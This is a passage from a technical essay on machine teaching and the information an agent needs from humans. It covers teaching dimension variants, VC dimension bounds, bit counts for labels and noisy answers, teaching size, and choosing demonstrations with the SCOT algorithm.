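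All six examples are normally necessary. Extending the rectangle by one unit on one side adds only a strip of points, and the four possible strips don't overlap, so each side needs its own rejected point unless it is at the edge of the possible range. One accepted point isn't enough unless the rectangle is a single point, because no point in a larger rectangle lies on all four sides. A 100-by-100 grid contains about 25.5 million rectangles, and six examples are enough to identify any of them.

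### One item or none

Suppose the agent's goal is to flag either one particular payment out of 100 or none. If the goal is "flag payment 37", the teacher only has to show payment 37 flagged, because that example rules out every other goal. If the goal is "flag none", the teacher has to show all 100 payments unflagged, because each one rules out only one other goal.

Moran, Shpilka and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching and compressing for low VC-dimension*, use this class to argue that judging a class by its hardest goal is often too restrictive. With *n* items, its teaching dimension is *n*, the highest possible, although the class is very simple. The average over all goals is 2*n*/(*n* + 1), which is less than two. For the 100 payments, a designer who reported only the worst case would report 100 examples, even though 100 of the 101 goals take only one.

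Reports should therefore also include the average, though it depends on the prior. For example, if there is a 50% chance that no payment needs flagging, the expected number of examples is 50.5. A benchmark designer usually knows the intended goal of each task, and can also report the number of examples needed to identify that goal.

The goal that accepts nothing also takes many examples to identify in other classes. Adding it to the conjunctions on 20 features raises the teaching dimension from 21 to 1,048,576. For each possible case, there is a conjunction that accepts only that case, so the teacher has to show every case labelled as rejected to rule them all out. *A Labelled Sample Compression Scheme* (Mansouri and Zilles, 2022) gives a less extreme example with 13 goals and five cases. One goal needs a single example, the goal that rejects everything needs all five, and the average is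 about 3.1.

### When the teacher and the agent share a convention

So far, the agent has treated every goal that fits the examples as equally good. But if a helpful teacher has shown it no flagged payment, the agent might reasonably conclude that the goal is "none", because a teacher who wanted payment 37 flagged would have included that payment in the examples.

*Recursive teaching* makes this reasoning precise. It finds the goals with the smallest teaching sets, assigns each of these goals its set, and removes them from the class. It then recalculates the teaching sets for the remaining goals, which now have fewer alternatives, and repeats until no goals are left. The *recursive teaching dimension* is the size of the largest set assigned.

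For the payments, the 100 single-payment goals are removed first, with one example each. "None" is then the only goal left and needs no examples, so the recursive teaching dimension is one, compared with an ordinary teaching dimension of 100. In the folder, "large files" is removed first. "Installers" then takes two examples because it no longer needs the new video, and the other four remaining goals also take two each. The recursive teaching dimension is therefore two, compared with an ordinary teaching dimension of three. In the example from Mansouri and Zilles, the recursive dimension is three and the ordinary one is five.

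In *preference-based teaching*, the agent ranks the goals and picks the highest-ranked one that fits the examples it has seen, so the teacher can ignore every goal that the agent ranks below the intended one. For example, if the agent prefers a box to any larger box that contains it, two opposite corners are enough to teach any box in any number of dimensions.

In a finite class, the best possible ranking gives the same figure as recursive teaching. To teach the lowest-ranked goal, the teacher has to rule out every other goal, so the lowest-ranked goal can go first in the recursive procedure. The next lowest can go second, and so on up the ranking.

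In *non-clashing teaching*, the teacher and the agent agree in advance on a set of examples for each goal. A goal's set may fit other goals too, but no two goals may each fit the other's set. With this convention, each goal in the folder needs only one example.

| Goal: delete the… | Agreed example | Other goals it fits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| old files | delete the old screenshot | never-opened files, screenshots |
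| large files | delete the new video | none |
| installers | keep the old screenshot | large files, duplicates |
| duplicates | keep the new installer | old files, screenshots |
| never-opened files | delete the new installer | large files, installers |
| screenshots | keep the old installer | never-opened files |

For instance, the example for "old files" also fits "screenshots", but the example for "screenshots" doesn't fit "old files", so those two goals don't clash. The *non-clashing teaching dimension* is the smallest possible size of the largest set in such an agreement, which is one here. *On Collusion-Free Teaching in Planar Graphs* (Khazaliya and Kuske, 2026) proves that it is at most one for every class of five or fewer goals. The folder has six goals, but only "large files" deletes the new video, so we can set that goal aside and apply the result to the other five.

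The advantage can disappear if the teacher shows only accepted cases, as people do when they demonstrate only what they want. *The Computational Complexity of Positive Non-Clashing Teaching in Graphs* (2025) gives the example of goals that accept a stretch of neighbouring points on a ring. Two examples are enough if the teacher can also show rejected points, but no fixed number is enough if the teacher can show only accepted ones. If the goals include "every point" and, for each point, "every point except this one", the only accepted example that can separate "every point" from one of the others is the point the other leaves out, so someone teaching "every point" has to show the whole ring.

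### The rule against collusion

Allowing agreements requires a rule against secret codes like the one at the depot, where a single parcel stood for a goal whatever the parcel's label. The usual rule, from Goldman and Mathias (1996), is that once a learner has settled on a goal, it must keep that goal when it sees more examples that fit.

This rule forbids clashes, in which two goals each fit the examples agreed for the other. An agent that saw both sets of examples together would have to stay with the first goal, because the extra examples fit it, and with the second for the same reason. The depot code breaks the rule because "red" and "square" both reject the two parcels that stood for them. Non-clashing teaching needs the fewest examples of any method that follows the rule, at least when the teacher shows all the examples at once.

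A convention can follow the rule and still be unnatural and require extra information. Nobody would guess that "keep the new installer" means "delete the duplicates". The agent can read it that way only because it already has the table of agreed examples. The table doesn't reveal which goal the person has, but without it the example leaves three goals possible. If the person has to explain the table to the agent, the explanation should count towards the human information. Recursive teaching requires less explanation, because a teacher and an agent that know the same goal class can each calculate the order for themselves, although each still has to know that the other is using it.

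A benchmark therefore can't safely use the ordinary teaching dimension as a lower limit, because an agent that shares a convention with whoever chose the examples could identify the goal from fewer. The non-clashing teaching dimension is safer, provided both obey the rule against collusion. Conventions can also mislead an agent when the person isn't following them. For example, an agent that takes silence to mean "flag none" will be wrong if the person hadn't got round to payment 37.

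### Teaching and VC dimension

Researchers have long wanted to know how these figures relate to the *VC dimension*, the largest number of cases that the goals in a class can label in every possible combination. The VC dimension largely determines how many random examples a learner needs to get a goal approximately right. The six goals for the folder have a VC dimension of two. Between them, they label the old screenshot and the new installer in all four combinations of "delete" and "keep", but doing the same for three files would take eight goals.

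The ordinary teaching dimension can be far larger than the VC dimension. If the possible goals are to flag one of 100 payments or none, the VC dimension is one, because no goal flags two payments. An agent that never flags anything is approximately right, since it labels at least 99 of the 100 payments correctly, but an agent needs all 100 examples to be certain that the goal is "none".

The recursive teaching dimension of a class of *N* goals is at most log₂ *N*. If we take any case on which the goals disagree and keep only the goals that give it the less common label, we eliminate at least half of them. Repeating this leaves a single goal after at most log₂ *N* cases, and those labeled cases are a teaching set for it. Every class therefore contains a goal that can be taught with at most log₂ *N* examples. The same is true of the goals that remain after each round of recursive teaching,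 so the recursive teaching dimension for a million goals is at most 19.

*Recursive Teaching Dimension, VC-Dimension and Sample Compression* (Doliwa, Fan and colleagues, 2014) studied whether the VC dimension could give a limit that doesn't depend on the number of goals. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Recursive Teaching Dimension of Finite VC Classes* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2017) proved such a limit, which grows with the square of the VC dimension. The table shows what is known as of December 2026, where *d* is the VC dimension.

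| Quantity | Best general upper limit | Largest known values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Teaching dimension | none in terms of *d* | unlimited, even for *d* = 1 |
| Recursive teaching dimension | about 39.4*d*² | 5*d*/3 |
| Non-clashing teaching dimension | a constant times *d*² | *d* |
| Examples kept in sample compression | a constant times *d*² log² *d* | *d* |

The constants in the quadratic limit are so large that it is useless for small classes. With *d* = 1, it allows a recursive teaching dimension as high as 35, but the true maximum is 1. It is still unknown whether the recursive teaching dimension is always at most a constant times *d*.

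It is also unknown whether the non-clashing figure can exceed *d*. *The No-Clash Teaching Dimension is Bounded by VC Dimension* claimed in April 2026 that it can't in finite classes, but the proof must contain a mistake. The proof uses recursive teaching: it removes goals in rounds, each time assigning a goal *d* examples that fit no other remaining goal. If this worked for every class, the recursive figure would never exceed *d* either, but it does in some known classes. Six months later, Khazaliya and Kuske still treated the question as open. They settled it for one family, in which each goal accepts one point of a planar network (one that can be drawn without crossing lines) and the points directly connected to it. Two examples are always enough for this family, but deciding whether one is enough is NP-complete.

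The last row of the table concerns a related problem, *sample compression*, which is to find how few of a set of labelled examples someone could keep and still reconstruct all the labels. For example, an agent that always chooses the smallest rectangle around the accepted points needs to keep at most four of them, one for each side. *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, November 2026) proves the limit in the table, which also allows a small number of extra bits. An AI system running on Google's Gemini 4 found the proof autonomously. The previous limit grew exponentially with *d*, and the conjecture that a constant times *d* is enough is still open.

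The new method reconstructs the labels by a weighted vote among goals, so the result may not be a goal in the class. Someone who wants the agent to end up with one of the listed goals therefore can't rely on the smaller figure. *Proper sample compression schemes for VC classes* (Chernikov, 2026) proves that the best limit in that case is still exponential.

Computing the recursive figure by exhaustive search is slow but not exponentially slow, because each round needs to try only sets of up to log₂ *N* cases. *A Note on Hardness of Computing Recursive Teaching Dimension* (2023) proved that no algorithm could be much faster if the Exponential Time Hypothesis was true. Under this hypothesis, roughly, some logic puzzles take exponential time to solve. An OpenAI model refuted it in October 2026, so the 2023 result no longer rules out a faster algorithm. Nothing has changed yet for anyone with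 a real table, because the algorithm behind the refutation is itself an exhaustive search on every input that fits in a computer's memory, according to Szeider's calculation in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*.

### Infinite goal classes

With infinitely many goals, there may be no finite teaching set. Moran and colleagues give the example of goals that accept every fraction below some threshold, where the threshold can be any fraction. If the threshold is ½, showing that ½ is rejected rules out every higher threshold. But however close to ½ an accepted example is, there are thresholds between the two that still fit both examples. This class has a VC dimension of one, but identifying any goal in it takes infinitely many examples.

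Often the agent only needs to get close to the goal, and two examples are enough for that. Alternatively, if the convention is that the agent always picks the highest threshold that fits the examples, the single rejected example ½ identifies the goal exactly.

More generally, suppose the agent ranks infinitely many goals first, second, third and so on. To teach the tenth goal, the teacher only has to rule out the nine above it, which takes at most nine examples. Every goal then has a finite teaching set, although there may be no upper limit on the size of these sets. *Finite Biased Teaching with Infinite Concept Classes* (2018) develops this idea with a bias that the teacher and learner share, and includes running time in its measure of a goal's complexity. It also points out that the classical teaching dimension in effect treats all goals as equally likely, which is often unrealistic.

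Without such a ranking, it may be impossible even to tell whether the figure is finite. *From Undecidability of Non-Triviality and Finiteness to Undecidability of Learnability* (2021) constructs classes for which no algorithm can decide this. *Classifying the Arithmetical Complexity of Teaching Models* (2016) shows that some related questions are harder still. Even a machine that could determine whether any program will stop could not answer them.

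A benchmark can avoid all this by fixing a finite set of cases and treating goals that agree on all of them as equivalent. With 50 cases, for example, no goal needs more than 50 examples. But the figure then doesn't cover what the agent would do in any other case.

### When the agent chooses the questions

An agent that asks its own questions may need far more labelled cases than the teaching dimension. Suppose exactly one of the 100 payments needs flagging, so "none" is no longer possible. Every goal now has a teaching set of one example, but the agent still needs 99 queries in the worst case, because each "no" rules out only one payment.

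The *extended teaching dimension* captures this difference. For each way of labelling the cases, including labellings that match no goal in the class, there is a smallest number of labels someone has to reveal before at most one goal fits. The extended teaching dimension is the largest of these numbers. In the payment example, the labelling that flags nothing matches no goal, and someone has to reveal 99 of its labels before only one goal is left.

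In the worst case, the agent needs at least this many queries, because the answers could follow the hardest labelling until only one goal remains. It also needs at least log₂ *N* queries to identify one of *N* goals, because each yes/no answer may rule out no more than half of those remaining.

The agent never needs to ask about more cases than the product of the two numbers. It first works out which label most of the remaining goals give each case. By definition, there is a set of cases, no bigger than the extended teaching dimension, on which at most one goal matches all the majority labels. The agent asks about those cases. If every answer matches the majority label, the agent has found the goal. If an answer differs, it rules out at least half the remaining goals, and the agent repeats the process with the rest.

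For a threshold with a thousand possible positions, the extended teaching dimension is two and log₂ *N* is just under ten, so the agent needs between 10 and 19 queries. Repeated halving takes ten. For the 100 payments, the range is much wider, from 99 to 657, and the agent actually needs 99 queries.

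## Converting examples and answers into bits

A teacher can use a single example to show an agent which one of 100 payments to flag, while an agent that asks its own questions may need to ask 99. If the labels are correct, the total in bits is the same in both cases.

### How many bits a goal takes

If an agent considers *N* goals equally likely, identifying one of them takes log₂ *N* bits, which is how many times *N* must be halved to reach one. Identifying one of the six parcel goals takes 2.58 bits, and identifying one of a million goals takes 19.9.

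If the goals aren't equally likely, identifying a goal with prior probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the worker wants red parcels and a 10% chance for each of the other five goals. Red then takes 1 bit and each of the others takes 3.32. If those chances are accurate, the average is 2.16 bits.

An agent with a wrong prior needs more bits on average. If the worker wants red half the time but the agent treats all six goals as equally likely, it needs 2.58 bits every time, 0.42 more than the average with the right prior. *Bounds on the Sample Complexity of Bayesian Learning Using Information Theory* (Haussler, Kearns and Schapire, 1994) derives this penalty for any pair of true and assumed priors. The penalty has no upper limit. An agent that gives the true goal a probability of one in a thousand needs about 10 bits to identify it, and an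 agent that gives it zero probability can never learn it.

### Why two labels are enough for six goals

The worker's two labels identified one parcel goal among six. The number of bits each label supplied is its *surprise*, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability the agent gave that label.

The worker first showed a parcel that was red, square and large, and accepted it. Three of the six goals accept that parcel, so the agent gave "accept" a probability of 1/2, and the label carried 1 bit. The worker also accepted the second parcel, which was red, round and small. Of the three remaining goals, only "red" accepts it, so "accept" had a probability of 1/3 and carried log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. The two labels together carried 2.58 bits, which is log₂ 6.

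A yes/no label can therefore carry more than one bit, but Haussler and colleagues show that it can't on average. If the agent had picked the second parcel itself, it would have expected "reject" two times in three, an answer that carries only 0.58 bits. The average over both answers is 0.92 bits.

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) describes the one-bit limit as a common confusion. In the paper's example, a learner considers *m* rules equally likely and sees a label that only one of them predicts. That single label removes log₂ *m* bits of uncertainty.

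The sum always works out this way if the labels are correct. Suppose *n*₁ of the *N* equally likely goals remain after the first label, *n*₂ after the second, and so on until one is left. The agent gave the first label a probability of *n*₁/*N*, the second *n*₂/*n*₁, and so on. In the product of these probabilities everything cancels except 1/*N*, so the surprises add up to

log₂(*N*/*n*₁) + log₂(*n*₁/*n*₂) + … + log₂(*n*ₘ₋₁/1) = log₂ *N*.

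If the goals aren't equally likely, the same cancellation gives a total of −log₂ of the intended goal's prior probability. If the agent only has to find a set of equivalent goals, the total is −log₂ of that set's prior probability. A label that the agent could predict with certainty adds zero bits.

The agent that has to flag either one payment out of 100 or none has 101 possible goals. If the goal is "flag payment 37", the label on that payment carries all 6.66 bits. If the goal is "flag none", the teacher has to show all 100 payments. The first label carries only 0.014 bits, because the agent was already 99% sure of it, and the last carries 1 bit, because it decides between the two remaining goals. The 100 labels together also carry 6.66 bits.

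This calculation assumes that the agent learns nothing from which cases it is shown. If the teacher and the agent share a convention for choosing cases, the choice also carries information, and the bit count has to include it.

### What changes with who picks the cases

Suppose 1,023 invoices are sorted by size, and the goal is to approve every invoice from some point onwards. The cutoff can fall in 1,024 places, counting both ends, so finding it takes 10 bits.

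If the cut is between invoices 300 and 301, a teacher shows the agent those two. Rejecting number 300 leaves 724 possible cuts and provides 0.5 bits. Approving number 301 leaves one possible cut and provides the remaining 9.5 bits. An agent that chooses its own queries, halving the possible cuts each time, gets exactly 1 bit from each of its ten queries.

If the invoices are drawn at random, with repeats allowed, the agent has to wait until it has drawn both of the invoices on either side of the cut. On average, the first of the two takes about 512 draws and the second takes another 1,023, or about 1,535 in all. Most of those labels carry no information. Haussler and colleagues prove that the average information in a random label never increases as more labels come in. Here it falls quickly, from about 0.72 bits for the first label to 0.13 for the tenth and 0.01 for the hundredth. The first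 ten random labels carry about 2.9 bits in total, compared with 10 bits for ten queries.

| Goal | Bits | Examples from a teacher | Agent's own queries, at worst | Random draws, on average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A cut inside the row of 1,023 invoices | 10 | 2 | 10 | 1,535 |
| "Flag payment 37" (one of 100, or none) | 6.66 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| "Flag none" (one of 100, or none) | 6.66 | 100 | 100 | 519 |
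| 100 separate yes/no decisions | 100 | 100 | 100 | 519 |

In the last row, any of the 100 cases could have either label, regardless of the others. Every new label therefore carries exactly 1 bit, so a teacher who knows the goal can't do better than an agent that doesn't. The random figure is the answer to the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many random draws it takes to see each of *n* items at least once. Donoway and colleagues use the problem to model tasks that a learner can't generalise on until it has seen an example of every concept.

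### A lower limit from counting

A designer who knows only the number of goals and cases can still calculate a lower limit on the information an agent needs from humans. To be sure of identifying one of *N* goals, an agent that asks yes/no questions needs at least log₂ *N* answers, rounded up, which is 20 for a million goals.

A teacher can use fewer examples because the choice of cases also carries information. With 1,000 cases, there are 2,000 possible single examples and 1,998,000 possible pairs. Each set of examples can identify at most one goal. So out of a million goals, at most 2,001 can be identified with fewer than two examples, counting one that the agent assumes if it sees none, and the hardest goal needs at least two. This limit holds even if the teacher and agent have agreed in advance which goal each set of examples stands for.

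The true minimum can be much higher than the counting limit. For the payments, the limit is one example, but "flag none" takes 100. A suitable code can bring the number of examples close to the limit. *On a Combinatorial Problem Arising in Machine Teaching* (Håvardstun, Kratochvíl and colleagues, 2024) studies a scheme that goes through all the sets of examples, smallest first, and gives each one to the first goal that fits it and has no set yet. If a goal gets a set of four examples, each set of three that fits it must already belong to a different goal. With 1,000 cases, that requires at least 166 million other goals, so if there are only a million goals, none needs more than three examples. This scheme breaks the rule against collusion, because two goals can each fit the other's set. A designer who can't rule out such a code should use the counting limit.

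### When some answers are wrong

Suppose a person answers yes/no questions but gets 10% of them wrong at random, so the agent can no longer rule out goals completely. If the agent thought "yes" and "no" were equally likely and then hears "yes", it should multiply the probability of every goal that predicted "yes" by 1.8 and of every other goal by 0.2.

An answer that is wrong with probability *p* carries at most 1 − *H*(*p*) bits, where

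*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

*H*(*p*) is the average number of bits needed to tell the agent whether the answer was wrong. For *p* = 0.1 it is 0.47, so each answer carries at most 0.53 bits about the goal. Identifying one of a million goals then takes about 38 answers instead of 20. *Noisy Sorting Capacity* (2022) compares each query to one use of a noisy communication channel. For *N* ordered items, it reports that an average of about log₂ *N*/(1 − *H*(*p*)) queries is necessary and sufficient for the chance of a wrong result to approach zero as *N* grows.

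When answers can be wrong, the surprises no longer add up to log₂ *N*. If the agent keeps asking questions whose answers it can't predict, 38 answers carry about 38 bits of surprise. About 20 of those bits concern the goal, and the other 18 concern which answers were wrong. Adding up the surprise of error-prone labels therefore overestimates how much the agent has learned about the goal.

Being reasonably sure of the result takes more than 38 answers. Gretta and Price (2023), in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, quote a formula by Burnashev and Zigangirov for finding a cut among *N* positions with at most a probability δ of getting it wrong. The average number of queries is

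(log₂ *N* + log₂(1/δ) + log₂((1 − *p*)/*p*)) / (1 − *H*(*p*)).

For a million positions and a 1% chance of failure, that is 56 queries. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) proves a lower bound for large *N*, and its main terms come to about 42 queries here. Simple repetition would take 220 queries, because getting the overall chance of failure below 1% by majority vote requires asking each of the 20 questions 11 times.

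The efficient methods keep a probability for every position and ask about the item in the middle, where the cut is equally likely to be on either side. *Deterministic and Probabilistic Binary Search in Graphs* (2015) traces this rule to Horstein and cites a proof by Jedynak and colleagues that the rule minimizes the agent's remaining uncertainty.

All of this assumes that mistakes are independent. If someone misunderstands a question and gives the same wrong answer every time, asking again doesn't help. People may also make more mistakes about cases near the cut. Gretta and Price allow for this by letting the error rate vary from item to item, and they ask only for a position close enough to the true one. This is often enough, since nearby cuts may lead to equally acceptable behaviour.

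### Multiple choice, comparisons and free text

An answer with *k* options carries at most log₂ *k* bits. With four options that is 2 bits, so ten answers could identify one of a million goals. Five things can be ranked in 120 ways, so a ranking carries at most 6.9 bits. Errors lower these figures. If a person picks the right option out of four 90% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other three at random, each answer carries at most 1.37 bits, and identifying one of a million goals takes about 15 answers. *Quantum Search in an Ordered List via Adaptive Learning* gives a method for this kind of search among *N* items. The number of answers it needs is log₂ *N* divided by the information per answer, plus smaller terms.

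A comparison between two options carries at most 1 bit, and much less if the person finds them about equally good. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (Li, Chang and Garcia, 2026) uses a common formula to model such choices in an agent that learns which films a person likes. If the person values film A at *a* and film B at *b*, the agent assumes they will choose A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(*a* − *b*)/0.1)). Suppose the agent knows how far apart the two values are but not which film is better. If the difference is 0.3, the person picks the worse film 4.7% of the time, and the answer carries 0.72 bits. If the difference is 0.1, they pick the worse film 27% of the time, and the answer carries only 0.16 bits.

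Free text is harder to measure because most of the surprise in a sentence has nothing to do with the goal. "Just the red ones, please" and "I only need red" may surprise an agent by different amounts, but they give it the same information about the goal. That information is log₂(probability after/probability before), where both probabilities are for the intended goal. A message that raises the probability of "red" from 1/6 to 0.96 supplies 2.53 bits, and no message, however long, can supply more than the full 2.58.

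The missing 0.05 or 0.06 bits are −log₂ 0.96. Zhu uses this quantity as the teacher's loss, adds a penalty for each example, and chooses the examples that minimize the sum. A teacher following this rule may stop before the learner is certain. If the learner's prior is very firm and the penalty per example is high, it may be best not to teach at all.

### Choosing the most informative question

An agent can use the same quantities to decide what to ask. The *expected information* of a question is

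*H*(answer) − average over goals of *H*(answer, if the goal were known),

where *H* is the average surprise. The first term is how unpredictable the answer is. The second is how unpredictable it would still be if the agent knew the goal. Subtracting it keeps the agent from asking questions that the person would answer almost at random. If answers are always correct, the second term is zero, and for yes/no questions the best choice is the one that splits the remaining probability most evenly.

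Li and colleagues tested this rule on three tasks. In one, the agent has to guess a secret word from a list of 40, and after each guess it sees one of up to 243 colour patterns. Identifying the word takes 5.3 bits, and a pattern could carry up to 7.9, so one guess might be enough to identify it. The lowest possible average would then be just under two attempts, including the final correct guess. The agent that followed the rule took 2.29. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model, took 32 before training on that agent's games and 3.4 after. The skill didn't transfer to a type of task it hadn't trained on.

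The film task shows that an agent may not need all the bits required to specify the full goal. The person's tastes are described by eight weights with ten possible values each, which makes 100 million possible goals, or 26.6 bits. Ten comparisons with three possible answers ("yes", "no" and "no preference") can carry at most 15.8 bits, so the agent can't have identified the weights. Even so, the film it recommended ranked on average in about the top 7% of those the person hadn't seen. If a benchmark's score depends only on the recommendation, a designer should calculate the bits needed for that decision rather than for the full goal.

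The most informative question isn't always the most useful one, though. In *Information, prediction, and query by committee*, Freund, Seung and colleagues describe a goal with two separate cuts, such as one for weight and one for length. An agent that asks only about weight can gain a full bit from each question by locating that cut more precisely, but it learns nothing about length and keeps making mistakes there. Their remedy is to draw a case at random from those the agent will meet, pick two of the remaining goals at random, and ask about the case only if the two goals give different answers. This yields an average of 0.84 bits per question for any number of such cuts.

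When goals are open-ended, an agent can't calculate the expected information of every possible question. In *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), a language model playing 20 Questions keeps a list of animals that fit the answers so far and suggests up to 15 questions. The program then picks the one with the most expected information. *BED-LLM* (2025) also uses expected information to choose questions about people's preferences, with five multiple-choice questions. If each had four options, the answers could distinguish at most 1,024 preference profiles. Estimates of expected information depend on the list of possibilities, so if the list omits the right animal, a question that splits it evenly may do little to identify that animal.

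People also skip questions, so *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences* (2026) accounts for how likely a person is to answer. For example, if a question yields 2 bits when answered but only 30% of people answer it, it yields 0.6 bits on average. A 1-bit question that 80% answer yields more, at 0.8 bits.

### Counting the length of the examples

So far, each example has counted as one regardless of its length, but a single example could be a thousand-page document. Telle, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2019), in *The teaching size*, prove that some goals need only one example but that this example has to be arbitrarily long. They propose measuring the *teaching size* instead, the smallest number of bits needed to write down a set of examples that identifies the goal.

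In this setup, each goal is a program that turns one string of 0s and 1s into another, and an example is an input with its correct output. The learner picks the shortest program that fits the examples. One goal is to move the first digit to the end. The example 0100 → 1000 isn't enough to identify this goal, because a shorter program that drops the first digit and puts a 0 at the end also fits. A second example, 10010 → 00101, rules out the shorter program.

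Using more examples can reduce the total number of digits needed to identify a program. For one program, the smallest single example that identifies it is 0000 → 10001, which has nine digits. Two examples, empty input → 01 and 1 → 1, also identify it and have four digits in total.

Measuring size also makes it possible to search for the best examples. Only finitely many sets of examples have any given size, so a teacher can go through them from the smallest up. A search ordered by the number of examples would never reach pairs, because there are infinitely many single examples. Telle and colleagues prove that, with a limit on running time, the search by size eventually finds examples for every program that always finishes within the limit.

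In their experiments, the examples usually took fewer bits than the program they identified, and they conclude that showing examples can be more efficient than sending the definition. I think this is less general than the experiment suggests. They went through sets of examples up to 15 bits long and recorded the programs these identified, so any program longer than 15 bits was bound to be longer than its examples. The saving is also limited, because the examples and the learner's own code together describe the goal. The examples can therefore be shorter than the goal's shortest description by at most about the length of that code. Garcia-Piqueras and Hernández-Orallo (2021) explore this limit further in *Conditional Teaching Size*.

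The result is the opposite for the invoices. Naming one of the 1,023 invoices takes 10 bits and labelling it takes one more, so the teacher's two examples take 22 bits. Stating the position of the cut directly would take 10 bits.

Teaching size is the better measure when a person has to write examples that vary a lot in length, such as documents, programs and recorded demonstrations. The number of examples is more useful when the cases already exist and most of the person's effort goes into judging them. For example, a reviewer who labels 50 invoices makes 50 decisions, even if the labels take very few bits to write down.

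## Computing the minimum for tasks with many steps

In many tasks the human shows the agent a whole course of action, such as a route across a room, instead of labelling separate cases. With *inverse reinforcement learning*, the agent infers a reward function from such demonstrations, assuming that the person was acting to get a high reward. It can then use that function to choose actions in situations that nobody demonstrated.

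One route can contain a lot of information, because each step shows that the person thought the chosen action was at least as good as any other available there. Brown and Niekum use this to turn the search for the fewest demonstrations into a set-cover problem like the one for the downloads folder, except that the items to cover are conditions on the reward weights instead of alternative goals.

### From a reward function to a set of demonstrations

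The Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT) algorithm needs the human's true reward function as input, so a teacher or benchmark designer can use it but a learner can't. The six-cell grid, where the teacher walks around a grey cell to reach the top left, is small enough to show every step of the algorithm.

1. Find the best policy, which is a rule that gives an action for every cell.
2. Work out how much of each feature the teacher will collect from each cell, with later steps counting for less. This is easiest backwards from the end. From the bottom left the teacher collects 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 units of white, from the bottom middle 1 + 0.9 × 1.9 = 2.71, and from the top right 4.10.
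3. Compare the teacher's action in each cell with the three other actions. From the top right, the feature counts for going down and going left give the condition derived earlier, *w*₁ ≤ 2.539*w*₀.
4. Drop the redundant conditions. The grid has 15 comparisons, and 12 of them give the same condition, *w*₀ ≤ 0. The other three are *w*₁ ≤ 0.1*w*₀, *w*₁ ≤ *w*₀ and *w*₁ ≤ 2.539*w*₀. Since *w*₀ can't be positive, the last of these implies the other two, so only two conditions remain.
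5. List the routes the teacher could demonstrate, one from each starting cell, and note which of the remaining conditions each route gives.
6. Pick the route that gives the most conditions not yet covered, and repeat until none are left. Here the route from the top right gives both, so the algorithm stops after one demonstration.

In larger tasks, step 4 uses linear programming, a standard method for maximising a weighted sum under inequalities. The program removes one condition at a time and checks whether weights that satisfy all the others could violate that condition. If they can't, the condition is redundant.

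The procedure solves the task only once, for the teacher's own reward function. Testing sets of demonstrations directly would require running the learner on every set.

### Why an earlier method stopped too soon

In *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*, Cakmak and Lopes (2012) had already proposed a way to choose demonstrations. They measured the learner's uncertainty as a volume, the share of all possible weights that still fit the demonstrations. Their program estimates this volume by drawing weights at random and counting how many fit. It keeps adding whichever demonstration shrinks the volume most until the volume falls below a chosen threshold.

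On a map with two kinds of terrain, it picked a single route to demonstrate, starting where the long way and the short way are almost equally good, because the teacher's choice there reveals the most about the penalty for crossing each terrain. Learners that saw routes from random starting points needed about 16 times as many demonstrations to do equally well on that map, and about eight times as many on another.

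A small volume doesn't guarantee correct behaviour, though. The few weights that remain may include some that send the agent through the grey cell, and the right threshold differs from task to task. The estimate also fails when there are many features. If the right weights take up a millionth of the space, 100,000 random points will usually miss them all, and the program will estimate the remaining uncertainty as zero.

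Exact ties cause the same error. Suppose two actions in one cell are equally good but lead to different features. A teacher who demonstrates both shows that two weighted sums are exactly equal, which confines the weights to a flat slice of the space. The slice has no volume, so the program stops, even if the slice contains many different goals.

Brown and Niekum compared the two methods on 20 random 9-by-9 grids with eight features. Each demonstration was a single step: one cell and the teacher's action there. They ran the volume method until no further step reduced its estimate, then gave each method's steps to the same learner and counted the cells where the learner's policy chose a wrong action.

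| Method | Steps shown | Wrong actions | Computing time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Volume, 100,000 random points | 5.15 | 31.4% | 9 minutes |
| Volume, 1 million points | 6.65 | 19.6% | 27 minutes |
| Volume, 10 million points | 8.45 | 18.6% | 2.9 hours |
| SCOT | 17.16 | 0.67% | 1 second |
| SCOT, redundant conditions kept | 66.74 | 0.62% | 12 seconds |
| Random steps | 17.70 | 10.1% | none |

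A designer using the volume method would have reported that five to eight steps were enough, when the learner still got a fifth to a third of its actions wrong. Dropping redundant conditions also matters, because without it SCOT demonstrated most of the 81 cells for almost no gain in accuracy.

A single step can be ambiguous in a way the table doesn't show, because SCOT's conditions assume that the learner knows what the teacher will do next. In the six-cell grid, "down" from the top right gives both conditions on its own, so SCOT would stop after that step. But the learner might then think that white cells are rewarding and that the teacher plans to keep moving among them forever. Showing the rest of the route rules this out. The problem can't have been serious in the 9-by-9 grids, where fewer than 1% of actions were wrong.

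### Is the answer a lower bound?

Brown and Niekum say that SCOT comes within a factor of 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of the minimum number of demonstrations. But that guarantee applies to a different problem, covering as many conditions as possible with a fixed number of demonstrations. If the best three demonstrations cover 12 conditions, the greedy method's first three cover at least nine. It may need several more to cover the rest, and the guarantee doesn't limit how many. Cakmak and Lopes apply the same figure correctly, to the amount of uncertainty that the chosen demonstrations remove.

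The correct limit for SCOT is logarithmic, as it was for labelled cases. If no demonstration covers more than *n* conditions, the greedy method uses at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n* times the minimum number of demonstrations, and this factor is never more than 1 + ln *n*. *Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent* (2023) gives a similar guarantee for an agent that copies actions without inferring a reward. With *A* actions, its factor is log(*A* − 1), because each demonstrated action yields one comparison with each of the others. Strictly, the factor should be the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(*A* − 1), since the logarithm is zero when there are two actions.

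With four actions in the 9-by-9 grids, a single step covers at most three conditions, so SCOT uses at most 1.83 times the minimum number of steps. The minimum therefore averages at most 17.16 steps and, unless exact ties make some conditions interchangeable, at least 9.3. A 20-step demonstration could cover up to 60 conditions, which raises the factor to 4.7.

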